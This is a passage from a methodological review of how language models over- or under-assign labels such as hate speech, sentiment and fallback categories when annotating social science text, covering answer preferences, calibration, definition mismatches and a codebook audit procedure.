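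### Leniency, overcorrection and neutrality

Kotte sorts these results into three patterns. A model shows *leniency* if it misses many harmful texts and rarely flags harmless ones, as Zephyr did with offensive tweets. *Overcorrection* is the reverse, which Mistral and Qwen2.5 showed on hate speech. A model shows *neutrality* if it labels strong opinions as neutral. All three models did this on abortion, using the label "none" too often.

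The names are useful for describing a single case, but Kotte's figures do not support using them to classify models. Zephyr was lenient on offensive language and balanced on hate speech. Mistral overcorrected on hate speech, but on offensive language its false negative rate was nearly twice its false positive rate. Kotte suggests suspecting leniency when the false negative rate is substantially higher, so by that rule Mistral was lenient on offensive language. Yet it labelled slightly too many tweets offensive, because most of the tweets were harmless. A rule that compares the two rates but ignores the share of tweets that are offensive can therefore be wrong about whether a model overcounts or undercounts them.

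The evidence for the neutrality pattern comes from one question and 280 tweets. Sentiment would have been a natural second test because it also has a neutral label, but Kotte reports only macro-F1 for sentiment, emotion and irony. Kotte limits the claim to the abortion question and proposes repeating the test on TweetEval's tweets about feminism and atheism. Still, Zephyr's shortfall in "against" labels is too large to be noise. Zephyr chose "against" for 27.9% of the tweets, while an annotator picking one of the three labels at random would have chosen it for a third.

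Another weakness is that the scheme covers errors in either direction on harmful labels. Almost any lopsided result on the next harmful label would count as leniency or overcorrection, so researchers can't use the patterns to predict which one they will find.

### Four questions about the same Bengali comments

Each of Kotte's questions came with its own tweets, so some of the variation may come from the texts. MultiSoc-4D, the Bengali dataset from May 2026, avoids this by asking four questions about every comment. Pramanik and colleagues had ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok sort comments from six social media platforms by topic, sentiment, hatefulness and sarcasm. People labelled 500 of the comments by the same rules. The table shows how many of the 500 received each of the main labels:

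| Label | People | ChatGPT | Gemini | Grok | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Topic: other** | 291 | 427 | 390 | 441 | 169 |
| **Topic: national** | 96 | 47 | 51 | 27 | 191 |
| **Sentiment: neutral** | 316 | 446 | 460 | 470 | 173 |
| **Sentiment: negative** | 90 | 23 | 29 | 19 | 231 |
| **Sentiment: positive** | 94 | 31 | 11 | 11 | 96 |
| **Hateful** | 46 | 9 | 11 | 10 | 26 |
| **Sarcastic** | 35 | 12 | 2 | 7 | 33 |

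ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok showed the same bias on all four questions. They over-assigned "other" and "neutral" by 20 to 31 percentage points and marked far too few comments as hateful or sarcastic. The instructions prescribed "other", "neutral" and "no" for unclear comments. The human annotators had the same instructions, but the chatbots were also prompted to prioritise neutral labels where appropriate.

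Claude's bias changed direction between questions about the same comments. It under-assigned "other" by 24 points and "neutral" by 29, and it labelled more than twice as many comments negative as people did. On hatefulness, it chose the default answer too often, as the other chatbots did, but by a smaller margin. Its count of sarcastic comments was nearly right.

ChatGPT's bias was larger on sentiment when measured in percentage points, but larger on hatefulness when measured as a ratio to the human count. It used "neutral" 26 points more often than the human annotators did (1.4 times their count) and "hateful" 7 points less often (0.2 times their count). The sentiment error would matter more for a study of the comments' overall mood, and the hatefulness error for a study of how much hate the platforms carry.

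In their text, Pramanik and colleagues put the chatbots' average at about a fifth of the human rate for hate and a quarter for sarcasm. The counts in their table give higher averages, 0.30 and 0.39 of the human rate, mainly because of Claude. Without Claude, the averages are 0.22 and 0.20. They also present the corresponding shortfalls, 79.9% and 75.0%, as false negative rates, which would be correct only if the chatbots made no false positives. If the chatbots made any, they missed even more of the real cases.

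The chatbots' agreement with one another did not reveal their bias. On a larger set of comments that all four labelled, they nearly always agreed that a comment was not sarcastic, and they never all agreed that one was. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among several annotators after correcting for chance, was −0.001 for sarcasm, no better than chance. The study names the chatbots but not their versions, so its figures may not apply to the companies' current models.

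### Fallback labels

The most consistent tendency in these two studies is over-assigning the fallback label, the one for texts that fit nowhere else. Three of the four chatbots over-assigned "other" and "neutral", and Kotte's three models over-assigned "none". Random errors would have had the opposite effect on the Bengali comments. People gave "other" to 58% of the comments and "neutral" to 63%, so an annotator that sometimes picked labels at random would use these labels less often than people did.

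Claude is the counterexample, and random errors don't explain its results either. It labelled fewer comments "neutral" than the humans did, and nearly all of the difference went to "negative". Its count of positive comments, 96, was almost the same as the human count of 94, whereas guessing would have raised both the negative and positive counts.

Mistral and Qwen2.5 both over-assigned the fallback label, "none", on abortion. On a yes-or-no question about harmful content, the fallback is "no", and both models under-assigned it by about 30 points on hate speech. The tendency to over-assign the fallback therefore doesn't hold across questions, even within one model.

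### Rare labels

The Bengali results suggest that some models overlook rare labels while others over-assign them. ChatGPT found 2 comments about technology, where people found 20 and Claude found 25. Claude also found 54 comments about entertainment, where people found 29. The language models that Ashwin and colleagues tested on refugee interviews also over-assigned most of the 19 codes, nearly all of which were rare.

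A newer model, GPT-5.1, over-assigned a much rarer label, hate speech. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), by Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, trained native speakers labelled 540,000 tweets drawn to represent a full day on Twitter in September 2022. On average across eight languages, 0.29% of the tweets were hateful. GPT-5.1 achieved high recall on these tweets only with very low precision, which means it applied the label more often than the annotators did.

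At such a low prevalence, avoiding over-assignment is very hard. A model that missed a fifth of the hateful tweets would have to wrongly flag fewer than 6 in every 10,000 of the others to avoid overcounting hateful tweets. For the hateful Bengali comments, at 9.2%, the limit would be about 200 in 10,000 at the same miss rate. So a label found in 5% or 10% of texts can be either over-assigned or under-assigned, while a label found in a few texts per thousand will usually be over-assigned unless the model almost never applies it wrongly.

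### Socially charged labels

Chatbots' bias on labels such as "hateful" varies in direction, even though developers train them to be careful with harmful content. Mistral and Qwen2.5 over-assigned "hate speech" in English, while all four chatbots under-assigned "hateful" in Bengali. Language alone doesn't explain the difference, since Zephyr under-assigned "offensive" in English. Models can also over-assign such labels in languages with less training data. *Explain the Flag* (2026) reports that detectors built on Claude and Llama both flagged too many Greek texts as hateful.

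Charged labels don't always have the largest errors either. Dunivin, Noori and colleagues (2026), in *Self-reflection in Automated Qualitative Coding*, used GPT-4o to label 3,149 emails in which members of the Apache Software Foundation, which oversees open-source software projects, discussed whether projects had succeeded. Each of six labels stood for a reason given in the discussion. One of the researchers then checked 60 emails that had received each label from the model:

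| Label | Share of the model's labels that were wrong |
|---|---|
| **Corporate involvement** | 8% |
| **Community vitality** | 12% |
| **Policy compliance** | 20% |
| **Cultural alignment** | 27% |
| **Technical and market significance** | 47% |
| **Mentor engagement** | 53% |

The model, the emails and the style of prompt were the same for all six labels, and none of the labels concerns a sensitive subject. The check covered only emails to which the model had given the label, so it measures precision, not net bias. For the count of "mentor engagement" to be right, though, the model would have had to miss more than half of the real cases, as many as it wrongly added. Dunivin and colleagues also found that GPT-4o gave several of the labels more often in the full collection than they had expected from their earlier test set.

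Classroom research shows a similar spread on uncontroversial labels. *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right* (2026) cites an earlier study in which precision ranged from 0.10 to 0.87, depending on the prompt and the concept.

### Results from stronger models

Newer models have made the variation much smaller on clear-cut texts. If a model's error rates stay the same, their sum is the full range over which its net bias can vary with prevalence. For Kotte's models that range was 44 to 76 percentage points on the two harmful-content questions. For the four inexpensive 2026 models that Wang and Song tested, it was 7 to 9 points on the template sentences of HateCheck and 10 to 17 on a second benchmark, CAD. (Balanced accuracy equals one minus half the sum of the error rates, which allows the conversion.)

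*Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (Hasan, Hasan and Sarkar, 2026) compared 17 models from 2023 to 2025 on Bengali hate speech and found that larger models were not reliably more accurate. The six labels included overlapping kinds of harmful content, such as "offensive" and "harmful", which makes the task harder than a yes-or-no question.

The performance of the strongest current models still varies widely between questions. In September 2026, Ibrahim and Zaki tested 19 language models on 18 social science tasks for *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026). Claude Opus 5 had a macro-F1 of 0.92 on types of figurative language and 0.30 on levels of empathy in peer-support conversations. Claude Fable 5.1 scored almost the same as Opus 5 on both tasks.

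Ibrahim and Zaki do not report net bias, but their accuracy and macro-F1 scores give some evidence of it. If every label is equally common in a test set and a model uses each label as often as it occurs, then precision equals recall for each label and macro-F1 equals accuracy. The scores for random guessing suggest that labels were equally common in the emotion and empathy sets. On emotion, Opus 5's accuracy and macro-F1 were both 0.62, which is consistent with little or no net bias. On empathy, its accuracy was 0.39 and its macro-F1 was 0.30, so it must have over-assigned at least one level of empathy and under-assigned another, though the two scores don't show which or by how much.

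Claude Opus 4.6's balance of errors also differed between the two Pinterest policies. Kotte measured the net bias of small models on three questions, but no test described here does this for a leading 2026 model on many questions. It is therefore uncertain how much such a model's bias still varies from question to question.

Even on a single question, a good overall figure can hide large differences. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 judge whether 25,974 German TikTok comments were hostile to immigrants. With a one-question prompt, it labelled 30.2% of them hostile. The share was 21.8% when the prompt asked first whether the comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy, and then whether it portrayed them negatively. Qwen3.5, a large open model, labelled 30.6% hostile with the same two-part prompt.

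GPT-5.2 probably over-assigned the hostile label, by about 5 percentage points with the better prompt and 13 with the single question. Crowd workers labelled 21.7% of a separate sample hostile, close to GPT-5.2's 21.8% with the better prompt, but comments that GPT-5.2 had flagged were over-represented in that sample. Hakimi and colleagues had filled 40% of the pool for human labelling with comments flagged under the single question, which make up only 30.2% of the full collection. The crowd workers confirmed about half of those flags, and reweighting the sample to match the full collection lowers the human share to roughly 17%.

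The bias also varied by topic. On welfare, Islam and violent crime, the share of comments that GPT-5.2 labelled hostile was 21 to 29 points above the human share with the single question, but within 5 points of it with the two-part prompt. On border control, it was 45 points too high with the single question and 49 with the two-part prompt. Qwen3.5's share on that topic was 55 points too high. There were too few comments on border control to affect the overall scores much, but a study of that debate using either model would have found far more hostility than the crowd workers did.

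Shared errors of this kind concern a particular topic or definition rather than a whole class of labels such as "rare" or "charged". Tai and Li found the same when they compared two models. Some boundaries between labels were difficult for both, but some effects of rewriting the codebook appeared in only one.

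## Why the bias depends on the question

GPT-5.2's surplus of "hostile" labels on border control has at least two possible explanations. The model might have an *answer preference*, a pull towards one answer whatever the text says, which makes it lean towards "hostile" when a comment is unclear. Or there might be a *concept mismatch*, where the model counts something as hostile that the codebook does not, such as a demand for stricter border checks. Both can produce the same net bias on one question, but they lead to different biases on other questions and need different remedies.

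### Label priors and calibration

The label prior is the probability a model gives each label before it has read any text, and it is higher for some labels than for others. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, measured it in GPT-3, a model from 2020, by replacing the text to be labelled with a content-free input such as "N/A". An unbiased model would give "positive" and "negative" a probability of 50% each. With one prompt containing two worked examples, GPT-3 gave "positive" 61.8%.

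Part of the prior came from the worked examples. When the prompt gave three positive examples and then a negative one, a small version of GPT-3 labelled nearly 90% of a balanced test set negative. Part came from the label names, since GPT-3 was more likely to output words that are common in ordinary text. When it sorted texts into 14 equally common topics, it chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist". Label names differ between questions, so the prior does too, even with the same model.

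Calibration divides the prior out. If $p_k$ is the probability of label $k$ for a real text and $c_k$ its probability for the content-free input, the calibrated probability is

$$q_k = \frac{p_k/c_k}{\sum_j p_j/c_j}$$

Suppose GPT-3 gives a film review a 58% probability of being positive:

| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| **Content-free input** | 61.8% | 38.2% |
| **Review** | 58% | 42% |
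| **Review divided by content-free input** | 0.94 | 1.10 |
| **Rescaled to 100%** | 46% | 54% |

The label changes to "negative" because 58% is below the 61.8% that the model gives "positive" when there is no text to read. With two labels, calibration amounts to raising the threshold for "positive" from 50% to 61.8%, so it changes only the labels of texts between those two values. The same preference can therefore produce very different biases, depending on how many texts fall in that range. If 20 of 1,000 texts do so on one question and 200 on another, the preference adds 2 percentage points to the positive share on the first and 20 points on the second.

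*RBCorr* (Bhatt and Ivanova, 2026) reports this kind of variation in 12 open models from the Falcon 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 families. Its test sets had the same number of texts for each label, so with two labels its bias measure equals the size of the net bias. For the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, the bias was 19 percentage points on questions about the properties of things, 20 on arithmetic, 31 on everyday knowledge and 41 on reading comprehension. The answer words were "yes" and "no" in all four. A correction calculated on one dataset kept at least 80% of its benefit on another in only 22% of the dataset pairs tested.

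Content-free inputs are also an imperfect guide to how a model treats real texts. On four-option questions, using them to correct for bias lowered the accuracy of the base Llama model by 10 to 14 points and made its bias worse. One alternative is to average the log-probability of each label over a batch of real texts and subtract that average, but this works badly for rare labels. If only 5% of articles report a protest, "protest" should have a low average, and subtracting it removes that correct signal along with the bias. Bhatt and Ivanova avoid the problem by averaging over about 100 labelled texts with equal numbers for each label.

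Labels of more than one word need a further adjustment. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that models can favour a label because of its length, and proposes adjusting each label's probability for length before dividing by the prior. All these methods require token probabilities, which some hosted models do not provide.

### Yes, no and the format of the answer

Survey respondents tend to agree with whatever the question proposes. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested five models for the same tendency, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. The nine tasks used legal texts, seven in English, one in German and one in Polish. Braun first had the models choose between two named options, then turned the first option into a yes-or-no question.

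In English, all five models chose the second option more often once it had become "no". Its share rose from 37% to 63% for GPT-4o and from 20% to 62% for Mistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model. Some of this increase may be due to the order of the options in the neutral question. The option that later became "yes" was always listed first, which would have favoured it if the models preferred the first option. In German and Polish, the share of "no" rose for some models and fell for others. Each of these languages had only one task, so the effect of the language can't be separated from that of the task.

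Whether the question asked if they agreed or disagreed with a proposed answer, the models rejected that answer more often than their choices in the neutral version implied. This could be a preference for rejecting, or partly confusion over the double negative in the reversed question. Braun concludes that the models prefer the word "no" whether it means agreement or disagreement, but the counts for the reversed question contradict this. If a model is asked "Do you disagree that this sentence is a definition?", "no" means that the sentence is a definition, so the number of noes should match the number of times the model chose the first option in the neutral version. GPT-4o chose that option 2,129 times but answered "no" to the reversed question only 1,476 times, and the other four models fell short by more. Braun compared the noes with the count for the second option instead.

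*Systematic Bias in Large Language Models* (Lu, Zhang and Wang, 2025) compared two answer formats on 213 news headlines. Five models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, rated each headline from 1 (very negative) to 6 (very positive) and also classified it as positive or negative. In the binary version, the models answered K or L, and each letter meant "positive" half the time so that any preference for one letter would cancel out.

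| Format | Share of positive judgments |
|---|---|
| **Scale from 1 to 6, with 4 or more counted as positive** | 39.9% |
| **K or L** | 24.6% |
| **"Is this headline positive?" ("yes" means positive)** | 23.2% |
| **"Is this headline negative?" ("no" means positive)** | 59.3% |

The ratings on the scale had no significant overall bias compared with human ratings, but the binary judgments were too negative. Switching from the scale to two labels in a study of the news would therefore have made the same headlines appear more negative.

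Reversing the yes-or-no question changed the share of positive labels by 36 percentage points. The models answered "no" to the first question 76.8% of the time and to the second 59.3%, so they said "no" to both in at least 36% of cases. Answering "no" to both makes sense for a neutral headline, although the instructions defined "no" as the opposite sentiment. Some of the apparent preference for "no" may therefore come from forcing neutral texts into two labels. Lu and colleagues had the models play survey respondents with particular backgrounds, so the percentages may not apply to ordinary annotation.

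Newer work shows that the direction of the bias depends on the model, although the 2025 results above suggest a general lean towards "no" or negative judgments. In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) asked 29 models yes-or-no questions about what follows from statements such as "Savir is probably going to be at the party". For each model, they calculated accuracy on questions whose correct answer was "yes" minus accuracy on those whose correct answer was "no". In the notation used earlier, this is $f-m$, the false positive rate minus the false negative rate.

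Fifteen models favoured "yes" and 14 favoured "no". The smallest Qwen 3 model answered "yes" almost regardless of the question (+0.84), while a small Gemma 4 model strongly favoured "no" (−0.66). Larger models were usually less biased, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 still scored +0.10 and Claude Opus 4.7 −0.25. If half the correct answers were "yes", Sonnet 4.6 would answer "yes" 5 percentage points too often and Opus 4.7 12.5 points too rarely. On the easiest type of inference, 28 of the 29 models favoured "yes". On the two hardest types, the models split almost evenly between favouring "yes" and favouring "no", which suggests that a model's own bias determines its answer when the content gives little guidance. Because the task was logic and most models had to answer without reasoning first, these figures are a better guide to the direction of a model's bias in annotation than to its size.

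Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated three biases that are mixed together in a "yes" answer: towards the word itself, towards its position among the options, and towards affirming whatever the question proposes. Ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models judged moral dilemmas in versions that varied the verb ("approve" or "oppose"), the order of the answers and the labels (yes and no, or A and B). On a scale where 1 is the strongest possible bias, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning leaned towards "no" by 0.91. The word accounted for 0.70 of this, and a preference for the last option accounted for the rest.

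GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning showed almost no lean when Huang reversed the yes-or-no question, but it favoured affirming the proposal by 0.42 when the labels were A and B. With "yes" and "no", a bias against the word "yes" may have cancelled out the bias towards affirming. Reversing a question can therefore make a model look unbiased when it isn't. Reasoning reduced Sonnet 4.5's lean by 0.70, but Luna's bias towards affirming fell only to 0.22 at the highest effort tested.

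Huang also found that all these pulls are strongest where a model is close to undecided. The fitted formula is

$$p_{\pm} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\theta \pm m}{s}\right), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's judgment on a scale from −1 to 1, $m$ is the strength of the pull (not the false negative rate), and $s$ is small if the model switches abruptly from one answer to the other. With $m = 0.2$ and $s = 0.3$, reversing the question changes the probability of a given judgment by 32 percentage points when $\theta = 0$, but by only 5 points when $\theta = 1$. So a test set of clear cases will hide a preference that appears on doubtful texts.

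Even the same model can lean towards "yes" on one task and "no" on another. In *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, Huang, Lu and Cai (2026) gave eight current models short stories about people's behaviour in six languages. With plain yes-or-no questions, every model leaned towards "no" in every language. On average, the models gave a judgment such as "wrong" 22 points less often when the question named that judgment than when it named the opposite. Claude Sonnet 5 was one of these models, but on Huang's dilemmas it leaned more strongly towards the word "yes" than any other model. The instructions differed as well as the stories, so the topic may not be the reason for the change.

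The same experiments give a good reason to avoid negative questions in a prompt. After a question like "Wasn't what Finn did wrong?", 31% of replies opened with a "yes" or "no" that contradicted the rest of the sentence, taking "yes" to mean "wrong" and "no" to mean "not wrong", compared with 3% after a plain question. A script that records only the first word would mislabel many replies to negative questions, even though the model's judgment was clear.

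### What the model already counts as toxic

A concept mismatch can bias a model's labels in either direction, even if the model doesn't favour any answer. Suppose a model counts violent marches, but not online campaigns, as protests. The same concept will lead it to over-assign "protest" under ACLED's codebook, which excludes both, and may lead it to under-assign the label under the Crowd Counting Consortium's, which includes both.

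Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, tried to measure this mismatch directly. They used nine models from 2023 to early 2025, including GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B, and six datasets of online comments that define toxic or hateful content differently. They asked each model to describe in its own words what counts as such content. They then calculated how similar the description was to the dataset's definition, using text encoders, which turn a passage into numbers that represent its meaning.

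Across the 54 model-dataset pairs, accuracy tended to be higher when the match was closer. After removing the average differences between datasets, the correlation was 0.41, with a 95% interval from 0.15 to 0.62. The match therefore accounts for about 17% of the remaining variation in accuracy. Three measures of whether a model had memorised the texts had no positive correlation with accuracy.

This evidence is correlational, as Casanova and colleagues point out. The calculation did not adjust for overall differences between models, so a more capable model might both write a better description and label more accurately without one causing the other. The measure predicts accuracy, but not whether a model will apply a label too often or too rarely.

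Their second experiment is better evidence about direction because they changed the definition themselves, relabelling each dataset with definitions from other datasets. Narrow definitions required an attack on someone's identity, such as their religion or gender, while broad ones included any rude or disruptive comment.

| Definition in the prompt | Reported bias in the positive share | Average stated confidence |
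|---|---|---|
| **Twitter hate speech (narrow)** | −12.1 points | 88.1% |
| **Fox News hate speech (narrow)** | −7.2 | 90.6% |
| **GameTox toxicity (medium)** | +0.5 | 86.5% |
| **OLID offensive language (medium)** | +5.1 | 89.1% |
| **General toxicity (broad)** | +8.8 | 85.0% |
| **Gaming toxicity (broad)** | +13.1 | 88.5% |

The baseline for these biases is unclear. The methods section defines them as the model's positive share minus the true share, which would make them net biases. But the results table marks the dataset's own definition as the reference and gives no figure for it, which suggests that the other figures are shifts from the share under that definition. If so, −12.1 is not a net bias, because the model may already have been assigning the label too often or too rarely under the dataset's definition. On either reading, the positive share differed by roughly 25 points between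 the narrowest and broadest definitions, so the definition in the prompt did affect how these models labelled the content.

The models' stated confidence was little help in spotting a wrong definition. It averaged 88.1% with the right definition and between 85.0% and 90.6% with the borrowed ones. A model can report high confidence that a comment fits the definition it was given, but it has no information about whether the researcher meant a different one. A confidence threshold therefore can't replace checking the definition against labelled texts.

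### Errors that persist

If models follow definitions, a better prompt should correct many of their errors. Casanova and colleagues had the models label texts "zero-shot", with only the name of the task, then tried other prompts on the same texts. They report that the other prompts corrected only 34.8% of the zero-shot errors, and conclude that prompting has limited power to fix errors.

The 34.8% correction rate probably does not measure the effect of better prompts alone. For a replication on another dataset, the paper describes the same method as pooling every prompt except the zero-shot one, including those with deliberately wrong definitions. With two possible labels, any change to a wrong label also counts as a correction, whatever caused it. A narrow definition that makes a model apply the label "toxic" less often will correct some false positives even if it is the wrong definition.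 The Twitter hate-speech definition, for example, corrected 73.7% of Mistral Small's errors but also made 21% of its correct labels wrong. The correction rate for suitable definitions and examples alone could therefore be higher or lower.

Other results support the conclusion more clearly. Giving the models the dataset's own definition raised average accuracy only from 80.3% to 82.0%. When six of the models received examples, then the definition, then a request to reconsider, they corrected 18.7% of a sample of errors and 8.5% of those made with more than 90% confidence. The models could see their earlier answers, which may have made them more likely to repeat those answers, and some of the apparent errors may be mistakes in the datasets' labels.

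On two tasks unrelated to harmful content, detecting irony and detecting subjective sentences, the definition raised average accuracy from 65.1% to 68.5%, while four worked examples raised it to 78.8%. The examples may have conveyed the concept better than the definition did. They also included equal numbers of each label, so they may have changed the models' preference for an answer as well, and accuracy alone doesn't show how much each effect contributed.

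### Telling the two causes apart

An answer preference follows the wording of the answers, while a concept mismatch follows the meaning of the texts. Researchers can therefore change one and see whether the bias changes with it:

| Change to the prompt | With an answer preference | With a concept mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| **Replace "yes" and "no" with K and L, using each letter both ways** | The bias shrinks or changes | The same kinds of text stay mislabelled |
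| **Reverse the question, so that "no" means "protest"** | The share of protests shifts | The share of protests stays about the same |
| **State the disputed rule, such as "strikes do not count"** | Doubtful texts of all kinds stay mislabelled | Labels change on strikes, if the model follows the rule |

The protest model from earlier labelled 14% of articles "protest" when the reference share was 10%. Suppose its estimate rises to 26% when the question is reversed. If its preference for "no" is equally strong both times, its estimate without that preference would be the average, 20%, and the preference shifts each estimate by 6 points. The original bias of +4 points is then the sum of +10 from the model's concept of a protest and −6 from its preference for "no". Removing only the preference would raise the original estimate from 14% to 20%, further from the reference share.

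The calculation assumes that the two questions are exact opposites. This is reasonable for "protest" and "no protest", but not for "positive" and "negative", as the neutral headlines showed. Luna passed the reversal test despite a strong tendency to affirm, so researchers should also try neutral letters.

Renaming a label needs more care when the label is a word like "toxic" instead of "yes". The model may favour or avoid the word itself, and the word also brings in the model's own concept of toxicity, so replacing it with a letter may weaken both causes of bias at once. *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (2026) separates these influences by attaching the definitions to different labels.

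A model with a stable preference for one answer should overuse it on every question, most strongly where many texts are doubtful. If the bias instead comes from a mismatch between the model's concept and the codebook's, its direction should depend on which concept is broader. GPT-5.2's bias on border control looks more like a mismatch, because with the two-part prompt the large surplus of "hostile" labels remained only on that topic. A general preference for "hostile" should have affected the other topics too. However, Hakimi and colleagues had few comments on border control and did not report reversing the question.

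Mismatch is easier to identify in Fang and colleagues' test of students' study goals, because clearer instructions removed most of Llama 3 8B's error. Mistral's opposite biases on hate speech and abortion are harder to interpret, because the tweets, the label names and the concepts all differed.

### The role of safety training

Safety training might broaden what a model counts as hate speech or make it more likely to flag a borderline post. Either change would help explain why Mistral and Qwen2.5 used the "hate speech" label too often, but not why the four chatbots used it too rarely on the Bengali comments.

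The experiments so far can't show whether safety training explains why the bias depends on the question. Casanova and colleagues tested nine models, all trained to follow instructions, and say they cannot separate the limits of a model's ability from deliberate safety constraints or tell which stage of training fixed its concepts. Bhatt and Ivanova compared models before and after instruction training, and the trained versions usually split their answers more evenly between yes and no. On everyday knowledge, for example, the bias of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 31 to 12 points. But instruction training includes much besides safety, and none of their yes-or-no questions were about harmful content. Isolating the effect of safety training would require two versions of one model that differ only in that training, labelling the same harmful and harmless texts with the same codebook.

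## Telling model error from faults in the codebook or the human labels

If a model labels 14% of articles "protest" and the coders label 10%, the 4-point gap could come from the model, the codebook or the coders. The model may not have followed a clear rule. The codebook may not say whether strikes count, so the model and the coders treated them differently. Or the coders may have missed protests that the codebook clearly covers. A better model or prompt is the right remedy only in the first case.

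### The codebook audit

Tai and Li propose a "codebook audit" to find out, before a model labels a full collection, whether the fault lies in the model or in the codebook or human labels. The audit needs two separate samples of human-labelled texts, one for diagnosing problems and one for testing the repairs.

1. Screen the labels. The model labels the diagnosis sample. The researchers pick out the label with the lowest F1, if it is clearly below the next lowest, and the label with the largest gap between precision and recall, if that gap is clearly not zero.
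2. Locate the confusions. A confusion matrix shows which labels the affected texts should have had and which they received.
3. Read the texts. For each major confusion, the researchers read five affected texts alongside the codebook and both labels, or up to ten if the cause is still unclear. They assign each disagreement to one of four sources.
4. Revise the codebook, one entry at a time, and only where the same faulty clause explains most of the texts they read.
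5. Test each version on the unseen texts. The results must not lead to further rewording, because the texts would then no longer count as unseen.

| Source of disagreement | What the researchers find | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| **Model error** | The written rule clearly supports the human label | Work on the model or the prompt |
| **Problem with the human labels** | The rule supports the model's label, or near-identical texts have different human labels | Report it and leave the codebook alone |
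| **Codebook defect** | The rule is incomplete, ambiguous or in conflict with another, and the existing concept settles what it should say | Revise the entry |
| **Substantive question** | The existing concept doesn't settle the case, so any answer would be a new rule | Ask experts on the subject |

The last two are hard to tell apart because it takes judgement to decide whether a missing rule follows from the existing concept. Two teams could read the same five texts and disagree.

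Tai and Li estimate that, in the final test, a revision has to correct about eight texts and introduce no new errors before the improvement can be distinguished from chance. If a fault affects 8% of the texts with a label, researchers therefore need about 100 unseen texts with that label.

### "Other" and "assassination" in Pakistan

The first codebook that Tai and Li audited sorts short news reports about political violence in Pakistan into twelve types of event. Llama 3.3 70B labelled 573 reports for the diagnosis and 1,045 for the test. "Other" had the lowest F1 in the diagnosis sample, 0.404. Human coders had labelled 50 reports "other". The model agreed on 21 of these and labelled 15 "assassination".

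The texts pointed to two defects. The entry for "other" said little more than that it covered events that fit no other category. The entry for "assassination" required deliberate targeting, but a clarification extended the label to any body found with bullet wounds or signs of torture. A model that followed the clarification would label an unexplained killing an assassination.

Tai and Li first checked whether the word "other" was itself misleading the model by replacing all the label names with codes. The F1 for "other" fell to 0.235, so the name had been helping. They then rewrote the entry to cover two situations: the report says too little about the attacker and the target, or the event lies outside every other category, such as an injury from unexploded ordnance. In a second revision, they limited "assassination" to bodies whose discovery came with some sign that the victim had been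 singled out. These are the F1 scores on the unseen reports:

| Label | Original codebook | "Other" revised | Both revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Other** | 0.429 | 0.487 | 0.535 |
| **Riot** | 0.725 | 0.773 | 0.771 |
| **Assassination** | 0.746 | 0.753 | 0.779 |
| **Average of all twelve labels** | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.734 |

The total gain for "other" was 0.106, with a 95% interval from 0.031 to 0.185. "Riot" improved although nobody had edited its entry, probably because the new rule forbids using "other" where a more specific label plausibly applies. The average barely changed because the model did worse on some labels. Its recall on government attacks on civilians, for example, fell from 33% to 26%.

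The revisions barely changed the net bias on "other", which was already small. Judging by the precision and recall figures, the model used the label for about 96 of the unseen reports before the revisions and 98 after, compared with 100 for the human coders. After the revisions, the model applied the label to a different set of reports, and more of them were labelled correctly. That helps anyone who wants to analyse those reports, but not someone who only wants to count them.

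The model under-used the label for government attacks on civilians, which Tai and Li attribute to inconsistent human labels. They give six similar reports of security forces destroying militants' hideouts or houses, none mentioning casualties. The coders labelled three as attacks on civilians and three as attacks on armed groups, while the model chose armed groups for all six.

The six examples may be more consistent than they look. In the three that the coders labelled as attacks on armed groups, the forces struck from the air, while in the three labelled as attacks on civilians, police or troops seem to have demolished the buildings on the ground. Six examples are too few to establish a rule, but other evidence suggests that the coders followed one. A small Mistral model that other researchers had trained on human labels from this dataset reached an F1 of 0.81 on this label, compared with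 0.60 for Llama. It could not have learned a distinction that the coders made at random. If the coders had an unwritten convention, the fault lies in the codebook, which leaves it out, and not in the model or the human labels.

### Two conflicting rules on credit and blame

The second codebook comes from Hunter's *Credit Claiming in the European Union*, which uses evidence from European Council summits to examine when governments claim credit and shift blame. The codebook sorts statements into credit-claiming, credit-sharing, blame-shifting and "descriptive", which is for statements that assign neither credit nor blame.

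In the diagnosis sample, Llama 3.3 70B labelled 70 of 172 statements "descriptive", while the human coders had labelled 50. The model found 41 of those 50 and added 29 that the coders had labelled differently. Tai and Li traced the surplus to a conflict between two rules. One listed statements about what Europe "must" or "should" do as descriptive, and the other allowed credit for things that had not happened yet, so a statement crediting a government with a future achievement fell under both.

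The revision added a rule that a "must" or "should" statement is descriptive only if it credits no specific actor. On 321 unseen statements, the F1 for credit-sharing rose from 0.589 to 0.653, and the scores for credit-claiming and blame-shifting rose by smaller amounts. The F1 for "descriptive" fell from 0.623 to 0.605.

Human coders seem to have had trouble with the written rules too. Tai and Li report that the original coders reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.78 after several rounds of training, while independent coders working from the published codebook reached about 0.43. The original team had probably settled many cases in discussion without writing the answers down.

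### The same error rates in the full collection

Was the model really over-assigning "descriptive"? Tai and Li drew their samples label by label, so only 50 of the 172 diagnosis texts (29%) were descriptive by the human labels. In the full collection the share is 60.5%, so the model's error rates have to be applied to that figure. For the diagnosis sample, the calculation is

$$0.605\times\frac{41}{50}+0.395\times\frac{29}{122}=0.496+0.094=0.59$$

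The model would label about 59% of the collection "descriptive", slightly less than the true share. The precision and recall figures for the unseen texts allow the same check before and after the revision:

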